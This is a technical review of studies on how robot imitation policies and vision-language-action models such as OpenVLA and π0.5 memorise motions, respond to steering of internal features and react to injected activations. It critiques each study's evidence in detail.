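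One result from Pan and colleagues is less convincing. They recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so that each situation would have only one demonstrated action. On Tool-Hang, flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on human demonstrations. The gap therefore shrank by more than half, from 20 points to 8, though the paper calls the narrowing slight. Having several demonstrated actions per situation may explain a good part of flow matching's advantage on this task, although the new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

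Pan and colleagues credit most of the advantage to refinement in steps. They built a policy with only two. The first step predicts the action by regression. The second receives 0.9 times that prediction and outputs a corrected one. During training, the second step instead receives 0.9 times the true action plus 0.1 times random noise. Both steps minimise squared error, so the policy makes no attempt to learn a distribution of possible actions. These are average success rates on Tool-Hang:

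| Policy | Noise in training | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | 1 | 46% |
| Regression with noise | Yes | 1 | 54% |
| Two steps without noise | No | 2 | 33% |
| Two steps with noise | Yes | 2 | 74% |
| Flow matching | Yes | 9 | 66% |

Neither noise nor a second step was enough alone. The researchers suggest that noise prepares the second step for the imperfect predictions it receives from the first. They also retrained the VLA π0 on LIBERO, a collection of 130 robot tasks. On one group of these tasks, LIBERO-10, the two-step policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, flow matching 81.6% and regression 78.0%. But on one image-based task, the two-step policy's success rate with one type of network fell from 90% at the best point in training to an average of 4% over the last five saved versions.

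Pan and colleagues found that when the robot was slightly off course, flow matching and the two-step policy stayed closer to combinations of what experts did in similar situations, which they call *manifold adherence*. They conjecture that this explains why both methods perform better on precise tasks, but they don't know what causes it.

Their finding is compatible with the lookup-table account but doesn't require it. A motion halfway between two demonstrations is a combination of expert actions, so it counts as fully adherent, but its similarity score is only 0.5. Both groups also attribute their results to sparse data. A small set of demonstrations leaves gaps that a diffusion policy fills with copies, and it rarely contains conflicting actions for the same situation.

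In *RecallFlow*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) still attribute the popularity of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to model several possible actions. Their method replaces the random starting noise with starting points built from the robot's memory of earlier observations, so generation begins near the intended action. This could be useful even if the policy never has to choose which side of an obstacle to pass. Pan and colleagues leave open how often such choices arise when one policy learns many tasks.

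### Stored motions and the choice between them

A policy could repeat stored motions and still generalise in choosing between them. For example, a cup might stand where it did in demonstration 12, but in dim light and with a hammer beside it, so that the scene looks like no training image. If the policy repeats the motion from demonstration 12, it copies the motion but has to ignore the light and the hammer to choose it.

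The seven altered scenes in the study by He and colleagues test this choice. The diffusion policy chose correctly in five, which suggests that its selection generalises to some extent. But the pixel-by-pixel table chose correctly in six, so most of these scenes were easy to match. Picking the right demonstration isn't always enough to complete the task. At the training positions, the table picked the right one every time but completed the task only 63.3% of the time.

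*Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a policy that calculates each denoising step directly from the demonstrations, with separate settings for observations and actions. The first controls how similar a demonstrated observation has to be to the current one for its action to count. The second controls how closely the output follows the demonstrated actions, with low values producing copies and high values blurring them together. An engineer could therefore make the policy match observations loosely but copy actions exactly, or the other way round.

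A robot that only copies chunks of demonstrations could still follow a path that nobody demonstrated, by starting with a chunk from one demonstration and continuing with a chunk from another. A lookup table would also repeat a failing motion whenever the attempt left the scene unchanged, but so could any other policy without memory. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* that policies with only a short history of observations can repeat the same failing motion over and over.

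The cup experiments compared inputs with outputs and didn't intervene on the network's activations, so the claim that a diffusion policy searches for the nearest training image is still a guess about its internals. Researchers could test it by recording the image encoder's activations at two neighbouring cup positions and feeding mixtures of them to the rest of the network, with the starting noise held fixed. As the mixture shifts from entirely the first position to entirely the second, the output should stay close to the first motion and then jump to the second if the policy selects a stored motion, or change gradually if it blends motions.

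## Features that change a robot's speed, height and choice of object

Researchers have changed features inside vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as GR00T and π0.5 while the robot was working. Some changes shortened the robot's movements, made its arm lift a bowl higher or made it move to a different object. Researchers often assume that each quantity of motion, such as speed, has a single direction in the activations, and that a feature connected with a word such as "up" causes the motion the word names. Both assumptions hold in some experiments and fail in others.

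### Movements written as tokens

A language model writes its output as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. To turn one into a VLA, engineers train it further on robot recordings, which contain camera images, a written instruction and the commands that moved the arm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to handle the commands, which is to reassign some rarely used tokens to stand for movements. The output head then scores these *action tokens* just as it scores words.

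OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights, outputs seven action tokens at every step. Three set the gripper's movement, three set its rotation, and one opens or closes it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which divide the range of movement into small intervals.

If the range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is 2 / 256 = 0.0078 wide. A command of 0.30 falls into bin 166, counting from zero, and bin 167 stands for about 0.31, so rounding loses little precision. But the usual training treats the bins as separate labels, so when the right answer is bin 166, it counts bin 167 as just as wrong as bin 0. Suppose bin 166 has a logit of 5.0 and bin 90, which stands for −0.29, has a logit of 4.8, perhaps because some demonstrators went the other way. An internal error that adds 0.3 to the logit of bin 90 raises it to 5.1, and the command jumps from 0.30 to −0.29. If the head produced the number directly,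 a small error would usually shift it only slightly. The network can learn to give neighbouring bins similar scores, but the format doesn't guarantee that it will.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA could fail even when its activations were replaced with close reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variation, but OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks fell from 68.0% to almost zero at three of the four layers tested, and to 34.8% at the other. π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer.

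Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the bins. The failing robot mostly stopped moving, and because the camera image then stayed the same, it never started again. The two models differ in many other ways, but a closer comparison also suggests that the bins are responsible. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers. This version still succeeded 80% of the time on rebuilt activations.

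### Neurons that promote words

Häon and colleagues looked for steerable features without training an SAE. In a transformer's feed-forward part, each neuron i has an activation fᵢ, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector wᵢ. The output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

feed-forward output = Σ fᵢ × wᵢ

The vectors have the same format as the network's final activations, so researchers can apply the output layer to a single vector and see which tokens it promotes. In π0-FAST, a model related to π0.5 that outputs action tokens, one neuron promotes "fast", "faster" and "fastest".

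To see what robot training does to such neurons, the researchers examined ten from each layer of PaliGemma, a model for images and text, and ten from each layer of the VLA built on it. They looked for a pattern shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. Such patterns were about as common in the VLA as in PaliGemma, although the VLA outputs only action tokens. Their presence doesn't show that the robot uses them, because training may have left them unchanged. For example, one neuron in the VLA promotes Spanish first names, which have no obvious use in moving an arm.

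Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the neurons' top 100 tokens in every layer, and were most common in the last layer. Häon and colleagues conclude that the model starts planning its movements in the earliest layers, instead of processing the task first. However, their method assumes that early layers use the same directions as the output layer, which they may not. Further training on data from one type of robot mainly changed which action tokens the neurons promoted.

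### Fixing "fast", "slow" and "up"

Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA using groups of 10 or 20 neurons that promote words for fast or slow movement. They fixed the activations of one group at a value between 2 and 20 throughout each episode. They ran every setting on ten long simulated tasks, ten times each. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% farther with the "fast" neurons fixed than with the "slow" ones, and in one setting it moved 148.54% farther.

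These percentages compare two steered robots, so they don't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up, the "slow" ones slowed it down, or both. The size of the effect also varied widely, with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data) ranging from −0.091 to 1.419. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so some settings had a strong effect and at least one had a negligible effect in the wrong direction. Häon and colleagues still call the influence consistent. They report that all ten comparisons were statistically significant, but even a tiny difference can be statistically significant with enough data.

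In another experiment, they fixed groups of "up" neurons and measured how far the gripper moved along an axis they call Y. The average was 0.098 when they chose neurons from all layers, 0.086 from the later half and 0.007 from the earlier half. They interpret this as evidence that the meaning of movements is concentrated in the late layers. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the effect size for the difference between early and late layers was only d = 0.376.

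Häon and colleagues don't define the Y axis, so it is also unclear whether the gripper went up. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) also steered OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks, and in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* they count movement along y separately from upward movement. If Häon and colleagues used the same axes, their "up" neurons pushed the arm sideways.

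### A penguin, a seal and a real arm

Häon and colleagues also tested the method with π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They first trained the model on their own demonstrations, 75 of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. They carried the penguin at three heights and the seal at three speeds, but the instructions never mentioned height or speed.

For each direction of change (low, high, slow or fast), the researchers fixed six neurons at 10. Fixing the "low" neurons made the arm carry the penguin lower than in any other condition, and fixing the "slow" neurons produced the shortest movements per step. Fixing the "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

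Steering six random neurons also made little difference, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, although the researchers used only one random set for the whole evaluation. Adding words such as "low" or "slow safe" to the start of the instruction had less effect than steering the chosen neurons.

The speed test was only a partial test of steering, because the researchers computed the commands for all conditions at once but let the arm carry out only the unsteered ones. The "slow" neurons shortened the commands at each moment, but the arm never had to complete a task with those shorter commands.

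Jin and colleagues later tested whether the method could change which object a robot chooses. They told π0.5 to approach some chips and fixed the activations of neurons that promote words for red or yellow. Over ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random neurons, whereas naming the colour in the instruction clearly worked. Both the task and the model differed from those in the height and speed experiments, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones. In π0.5, a separate module called the *action expert* generates the motion, so an edit to the image-and-text model can change the motion only through that module.

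### Averages that hide the order of events

Häon and colleagues avoided SAEs because training one takes a lot of data, which is expensive to collect with robots. Other groups have since trained them on several VLAs. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann et al. (2026) used SAE features of π0.5 to change which object a robot chose when it had no instruction. Buurmeijer et al. (2026) changed the grasp and the chosen object without an SAE, using linear probes and small corrections along the probes' directions.

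In the π0.5 model studied by Grant and colleagues, the action expert has 50 positions, one for each command in an action chunk. An SAE can process each position separately or take their average. Running the policy on averaged and rebuilt activations cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE's error was at most 5% of the variation. Averaging removes the information about whether the arm should approach, grasp or let go at a given step, and an SAE that rebuilds the average accurately doesn't restore it.

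How researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network also matters. On OpenVLA-OFT, averaging cut success from 80% to 7% when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The drop disappeared when Grant and colleagues put them back as a correction instead, though a correction may also leave more of the original activations in place.

Averaging may also explain why Swann et al. found so few general features. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann et al. classed at most one in ten SAE features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest were active only in particular episodes or scenes, as if the model had memorised them. Swann et al. had averaged all the positions for each camera frame. Ahmed and colleagues trained their SAEs on separate positions and found many features that kept their meaning in new episodes and on a task that was not in the SAE's training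 data.

### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues wanted to know which SAE features a robot needs for its task. They marked the moments when the gripper's path changed, such as when it reached an object, and looked for features whose activity rose, fell or peaked at those moments. They then scaled one feature at a time:

h′ = h + (α − 1) × z × d

Here h is the original activation vector, z the feature's current value, d its direction and α the chosen scale. If z = 4, setting α to 0 removes the feature by subtracting 4d from h, and setting α to 1.5 adds 2d. Neither change affects the part of h that the SAE failed to capture.

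These were the success rates after removing a single feature. The ranges cover the four layers tested in each part of π0.5:

| Place of the edit | No edit | Feature tied to events | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image-and-text model | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, removing features that were merely very active lowered success by only 4 or 5 points, while removing features tied to events lowered it more. But removing a feature chosen for one task lowered success about as much on a different task, so these features seem to belong to computations that many tasks share.

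The collapse in the action expert is weaker evidence of what the features do, because a feature can be necessary for any sensible movement without representing a particular one. Removing features chosen only for their high activity was just as damaging in the action expert, and in one example the arm became unstable and ran out of time.

In the image-and-text part, redundancy may be hiding the effects of single features. Removing 16 random features together at its earliest layer cut success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. Grant and colleagues found that removing single features had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They attribute this to several features carrying the same information. The policy might also ignore some of those features, and removing them one at a time doesn't show which explanation is right.

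### Quantities with more than one direction

Jin and colleagues' attempt to change how high a robot lifts a bowl is the best evidence that one direction can control one quantity. In each of two simulated tasks, they scaled six features of π0.5's action expert, one at a time. In one task, multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and in the other a different feature added 7.2 cm. The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts at that setting.

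However, these two features were the ones that stood out among the twelve combinations tested. One of them was chosen at random, so ranking features by events did not reliably identify what controls height. The experiments also don't show that either feature represents height in ordinary use.

Ahmed and colleagues found that combining features in OpenVLA sometimes controlled the arm's movement better than using a single feature, and sometimes worse. In one group of tasks, the arm normally moved down in 34% of steps. Fixing the best feature for "down" at a high value raised this to 68%, and adding together the directions of all the features named "down" raised it to 100%. For one horizontal movement, however, a single feature raised the share of steps from 8% to 99%, while the combined direction raised it to only 20%.

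*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) challenges the assumption more directly. An SAE gives each feature one direction and one number, but a gripper's position in space needs three numbers. As the gripper moves, an SAE may switch from one feature to another, and nothing in its training groups those features together. The paper uses *block-sparse featurizers*, which give each feature a small block of directions, usually three. The length of the block's vector shows how strongly the feature is present, and where the vector points within the block shows which variant it is. Blocks with the values (3, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both have a strength of 5 but could stand for different gripper positions.

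The researchers trained both methods on about 52 million activation vectors from VLAs. In π0.5, they found a block that varied with the gripper's position in space during an episode, even though the model receives joint angles as input. In another VLA, MolmoAct2, they allowed 16 directions per block, and the blocks effectively used about five on average. This suggests that many features need more than one direction, but a method that allows several will tend to use them.

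To compare the two methods at steering, the researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the robot to pick up one of them. Then they changed as few features as possible to redirect its reach to the other. The percentages below measure the shift in new episodes against the shift from patching in activations from a run that targeted the other object:

| Where the researchers edited | Block features | SAE features |
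|---|---|---|
| The object's name, early layer | 83.8% with 2.2 features | 81.9% with 3.5 features |
| Image positions, middle layer | 84.6% with 20.4 features | 97.3% with 36.3 features |
| Last position before the action, late layer | 99.7% with 1 feature | 98.2% with 1 feature |

A single ordinary direction was enough in the late layer. This may be because the test used only two objects, so the difference between the targets lies along one line. Objects scattered around the table would better test whether a block is needed.

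The block features had a clearer advantage when the robot carried out the whole task. The researchers edited the object's name and ran 60 trials in which the robot had to put an object in a basket. With block features, the robot went for the other object every time and completed the task with it in 93.3% of trials. With SAE features, it went for the other object in 88.3% of trials and completed the task with it in 75.0%. The block edits used slightly fewer features on average (2.3, compared with 2.5 for the SAE edits), but each block contains three numbers, so the block edits were not really smaller.

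The paper also traces a behaviour to part of the training data. One block in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers retrained the model so that it did not learn from the moments when this block was strongly active, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. Afterwards, the robot took much longer to reopen its gripper when they closed it too early. The delay rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds according to a table in the paper, but from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds according to the text. The robot still completed its ordinary task in all 20 trials.

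### When the name and the motion disagree

A neuron that promotes a word may affect the robot's movement for reasons other than the word's meaning. One of the "up" neurons that Häon and colleagues found in OpenVLA also has the action token for 0.428 among its top five tokens. Holding that neuron at a fixed activation raises the token's score directly, regardless of the neuron's connection to "up". Two of the neurons used on the real arm, one for "slow" and one for "fast", also promote action tokens. Another neuron, in the "low" group, promotes "high" almost as much as "low", so it may relate more to height in general.

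Ahmed and colleagues named features by what the robot was doing instead of by words. For example, a feature could be named "move up" only if the policy was commanding an upward movement at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the same had to hold in new episodes. Dozens of SAE features in OpenVLA passed this test, but none of its individual neurons did. That casts some doubt on how cleanly neurons represent movements, though a neuron can fail the test and still be useful for steering.

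The researchers then fixed single features at 1.5 times the highest value recorded while training the SAE. In OpenVLA, this had the effect that the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Where they measured distance, the arm ended up 5 to 22 cm farther in that direction after 20 steps. Random directions of the same size never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. Values this high don't occur in normal operation, so the test is stronger evidence that the features can steer the robot than that the policy relies on them.

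In π0.5, editing the named features moved the arm in the opposite direction to the one expected. Without an edit, the arm moved in the positive x direction in 36% of steps. Holding the feature named for that movement at a fixed value lowered the share to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Doing the same with a feature loosely associated with movement in the negative x direction raised the share to 100%, and the robot failed every task.

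Ahmed and colleagues calculated which direction in the activations would most increase a given command. All nine named features they tested pointed slightly against that direction, and so did four ordinary probes trained to predict the same movements. The features were therefore not misnamed. In π0.5, the features that best predict a movement are not the ones that cause it.

The way π0.5 produces motion may explain why. It refines noise over several rounds, and in each round the action expert receives the half-finished command as input. A feature could track how far that command already points in the positive direction. Such a feature would predict the final movement well, but raising it artificially would make the command appear to overshoot, and the network would correct in the opposite direction. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this idea, but it fits their finding that, on a physical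 robot, 57% to 59% of the variation in the action expert's last round copied the command it was producing.

Features that steer the wrong way can still be useful for monitoring a robot. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy got the distance wrong or triggered the closing too early. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the feature for "closing next" was active while the one for "near the bowl" was not. They also trained an alarm on the named features to separate failed episodes from successful ones. In simulation with π0.5 it scored 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing, about the same as an alarm trained on all the activations (0.988). It raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the alarm trained on all the activations.

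The alarm is better for detecting failures than for identifying their type. A language model that wrote a short diagnosis from the record of active features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On a physical robot, even the main alarm was unreliable, scoring 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks. Operators had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

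## Replaying one task's activations during another task

A robot that puts a can of soup in a basket may be heading for the can it sees or for the place where the can stood during training. Steering one feature can't distinguish between these, because the can usually stood in the same place in the training data. Grant and colleagues recorded whole layers of a VLA's activations during one task and used them to replace the same model's activations during another, a method they call *activation injection*. They concluded that the models replay motions bound to fixed coordinates. Other experiments show that many VLAs do return to an object's old place, but the injection experiment would have produced much the same result with a policy that located every object correctly.

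### How images and language reach the action expert

π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T all have an action expert, whose positions get their information through attention. In *self-attention* they read from each other, and in *cross-attention* they read from the image-and-language part. The three models combine these differently:

- The expert in π0.5 has 18 layers. In every layer, its 50 positions read from each other and from the image-and-language model, PaliGemma, in one joint operation.
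- SmolVLA is much smaller, with 450 million weights. Its two parts have 32 layers each and run side by side, and the expert's layers alternate between cross-attention and self-attention.
- GR00T N1.5 takes the output of the twelfth layer of its language model, passes it through four more layers and gives the result to a 16-layer expert. The expert also alternates between the two kinds of attention, but it always reads the same finished result.

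### What the researchers overwrite and how they score it

Grant and colleagues first record a successful episode of task A, saving the activations of π0.5's expert at every step. They then start task B, which has its own scene and instruction. At every step, they overwrite the residual stream at all 50 positions in the expert's last two layers (16 and 17, counting from 0) with the recorded values. PaliGemma still processes the new scene. In under 5% of episodes, task B outlasts the recording, and the policy then continues without injection.

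To score the result, they compare the direction of the robot's commands with the commands it gives in each task without injection. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Δ = cos(injected, task A) − cos(injected, task B)

Suppose the command under injection is (3, 1), while the usual command is (2, 1) in task A and (1, −2) in task B. Its cosines with these are 0.99 and 0.14, so Δ is 0.85. A Δ above 0.05 counts as an *override*, meaning that the command's direction is closer to the usual one in the recorded task (A) than in the current task (B). The main score leaves out near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. It also ignores distance, so a command of (30, 10) would score the same as (3, 1).

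Grant and colleagues published other versions of the score that include the near-ties. Some of these compare the velocity of the gripper instead of the commands:

| Model | Commands, near-ties left out | Commands, near-ties included | Gripper velocity, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
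| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

X-VLA, a model with about a billion weights, has one of the highest rates only because 60% of its steps were near-ties. GR00T's rate falls almost to zero when it is calculated from the gripper's velocity instead of the model's commands. Commands also set the gripper's rotation and whether it opens, so they can resemble task A's commands while the gripper moves somewhere else.

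SmolVLA's 52.1% and π0.5's 99.6% aren't comparable. The SmolVLA figure is the average of 78.6% for injections into the expert and 25.6% for injections into the image-and-language part, whereas the π0.5 figure covers only the expert. The intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker. Its code runs the components of each layer separately, so the researchers replaced only the feed-forward output and left the rest of the residual stream alone. They attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its alternating attention layers, but the weaker intervention could explain it just as well.

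### A physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They recorded activations while the arm put a plush toy in a bowl and while it stacked a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block recording under the instruction to move the toy, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy recording under the instruction to stack the blocks, the arm reached for the toy in all 26 trials and completed the toy task in 18. The other eight failed only after the arm missed its grip. The arm did the recorded task in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 trials with random activations of the same size.

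Then they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm and injected the recording again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. If nothing was there, it closed without grasping anything. If the two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 contains *coordinate-bound motor programs*, stored motions tied to places in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

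### Why a replay doesn't show stored coordinates

Replaying last-layer activations would also send a policy with perfect vision and no stored coordinates to the old position in 50 of 50 trials. For example, if its gripper is at 10 cm along a line and a cup is at 30 cm, the policy calculates a gap of 20 cm and moves in four steps of 5 cm. A researcher records its last-layer activations, moves the cup to 42 cm and injects the recording. The output head receives the same activations and produces the same four steps, so the gripper closes at 30 cm, where there is no longer a cup.

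Something close to this happens in π0.5, as an appendix to the paper confirms. When the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 and also reused the recorded starting noise, the model reproduced the recorded command exactly. With different noise, the result was off by a fixed amount:

command = recorded command + (new noise − recorded noise)

The reason is that the injected activations fix the velocity in every round of refinement. If the recording went from noise of −0.4 to a command of 0.8, its velocities added 1.2. When the noise is 0.1, the same velocities lead to 1.3 instead of 0.8, and nothing corrects the error. The arm experiments reused the recorded noise, but the simulated ones did not. In two checks with fresh noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, for a command of size 1.03. The override score is still high, presumably because these errors point in random directions and largely cancel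 over an episode.

Most of the controls address a different objection. In simulation, random activations gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. This rules out the possibility that any large disturbance pushes the policy into some familiar motion, and it shows that the content of the recording matters. But the content would also matter in the policy that sees perfectly. Cutting the training data to a tenth left the override rate at 54 of 54, but replaying the last layers' activations should work in any competent policy.

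Partial injection looks more promising, because the live activations still affect the stream. With an even mixture of live and recorded activations, 34 of 35 episodes followed the recording, and with a quarter of the recording, only 4 of 35 did. However, the researchers mixed at both layers, so the mixing at the second layer acted on a stream that already contained some of the recording. Ignoring what layer 17 adds, the recorded share of the stream is 75% in the even mixture and 44% in the quarter mixture. The robot usually followed whichever source contributed more, as it would if the two motions were simply blended.

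One control casts doubt on the override rate as a measure of whether a task was reproduced. When the researchers injected the recorded steps in random order, the rate was still between 70% and 87%, compared with under 6% without injection. A robot that reaches, lifts and grasps in random order has not reproduced a task, so the score evidently captures the general direction of movement more than the motion itself. A stricter test keeps the steps in their original order and compares whole paths. By that measure, π0.5 stayed closer to the recording in 90.7% of episodes in one group of tasks, 86.4% in another and 45.8% in a group of long tasks.

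In the control relevant to stored coordinates, the policy ran on the physical arm without injection and went to the moved object, which is evidence against stored coordinates. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the locking therefore comes from the injected activations, although they don't report how many of these trials they ran.

They also concede that they can't distinguish absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene, because they never shifted the whole scene. Starting the gripper somewhere else would be another good test. π0.5's commands in simulation are displacements, so a replay should miss the recorded place by the same offset. To find out what the model represents, researchers could inject only an early layer of the expert and let the later layers respond to a moved object. If the arm went to the new position, the recorded activations would have specified an object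 rather than a place.

### What robots do when the object really moves

Moving the object without touching the activations gives better evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one, kept the instruction the same and noted where the gripper first closed. With five of six VLAs, it closed almost only at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a similar rate for a fine-tuned policy that puts fruit on a plate, which grasped the moved fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the original location.

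In a second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model still went to the place for the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The π0 models thus use the instruction to select a familiar place. This is similar to the lookup-table account of diffusion policies, except that here the instruction helps select the stored motion.

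π0.5 also has a working sense of where the object is. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that the bottle's name paid to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. To see whether this information affects the arm, they blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the expert. On the *grounding pathway*, image positions read the instruction, and the expert then reads the image. On the *direct pathway*, the expert reads the instruction itself. These counts leave out a few reaches that could have been aimed at another task's usual place:

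| Blocked pathway | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

Both pathways therefore influence the motion, and they steer it in different directions after the object is moved. In the original scenes, where both steer it the same way, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. That explains how a policy can depend partly on memorised places and still pass ordinary tests.

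Zhang and colleagues also used the two effects to correct the robot. At each round of refinement, they compute the velocity v with all connections in place and again with each pathway blocked. The difference a pathway makes is its effect, g for grounding and d for direct. They then replace v with

v + a × g − d

where a sets how strongly to amplify grounding. On ten simulated tasks with moved objects, or more precisely on the benchmark's full set of object tasks, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

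Memorised places therefore do cause failures in these policies, as Grant and colleagues suspected, but the policies rely on them to varying degrees. The physical arm followed an object that had moved 10 to 15 cm, and π0.5 in simulation sometimes does too, so it is incomplete to describe the model as a set of fixed motions.

### Choosing the goal and producing the motion

Grant and colleagues also propose that the image-and-language part selects the goal and the expert produces the motion. Their evidence differs from model to model.

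The evidence is most direct for SmolVLA. Injecting another task's activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the image-and-language part mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. Linear probes also read 58% of the simulation's true state from the expert's activations but only 13% from the image-and-language part's. For GR00T N1.5, the evidence comes from ablation. Zeroing any one layer of the expert cut success to 0%, while zeroing one of the four layers in front of it did less damage. This shows that the expert is fragile, but not that it holds the motion without the goal.

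In π0.5, a probe identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy at PaliGemma's best layer and 66.4% at the expert's best layer, a gap of 10 points. The paper reports a gap of 14 points because it compares PaliGemma's best layer with the expert's last layer. By either comparison, the expert holds a good deal of information about the goal.

Another experiment on π0.5 is hard to interpret. Copying 20 goal-related dimensions out of 1,024 from task A into task B left the robot able to do task B in most pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that goal and motion occupy separate parts of the activations. But copying 15 motion-related dimensions had just as little effect. Perhaps copying 2% of the dimensions is too small a change to matter in either case.

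The strongest test removes the instruction and tries to restore the goal from inside. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, which left the robot with several possible tasks. Then they edited the image-and-language part at the positions of the filler words, using activations recorded under the true instruction. The table gives the number of episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task:

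| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 91 of 100 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 100 |
| Filler and goal edit | 113 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 93 of 100 |
| Filler and random edit | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 10 of 100 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 100 |

Adding a single direction in one early layer was enough in π0.5, but the other two models needed a separate edit for each position. The method also worked on X-VLA in 50 of 90 episodes, but it had no clear effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert.

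These large, well-controlled effects show that activations in the image-and-language part can select a goal. That is not very surprising, because the instruction enters the network there. The edits supplied a missing instruction and were not tested against a contradictory one. They also don't show that the expert plays no part in choosing the destination. Zhang and colleagues found that in π0.5 the pull towards the old place depends on the expert's direct access to the instruction, which doesn't fit a clean split between the two parts.

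### Empty, negated and misleading instructions

If a scene allows only one familiar task, a policy can do well without reading the instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this with empty instructions on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the object tasks, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. The goal tasks all share one scene, so a policy can identify the task only from the instruction.

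| Model | Object tasks, normal | Object tasks, empty | Goal tasks, normal | Goal tasks, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

The pattern is clear, but the size of the effect ranges from almost nothing to total failure on the same tasks, and it also depends on the setup. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 scored 56.6% on the object tasks without an instruction, well above the 31.6% in the table. SmolVLA needed its instruction on the object tasks, but on the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, it scored 82.0% without one and 85.0% with one. Failing without an instruction doesn't prove that a model uses the meaning of the words, since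 unfamiliar text may disrupt its behavior.

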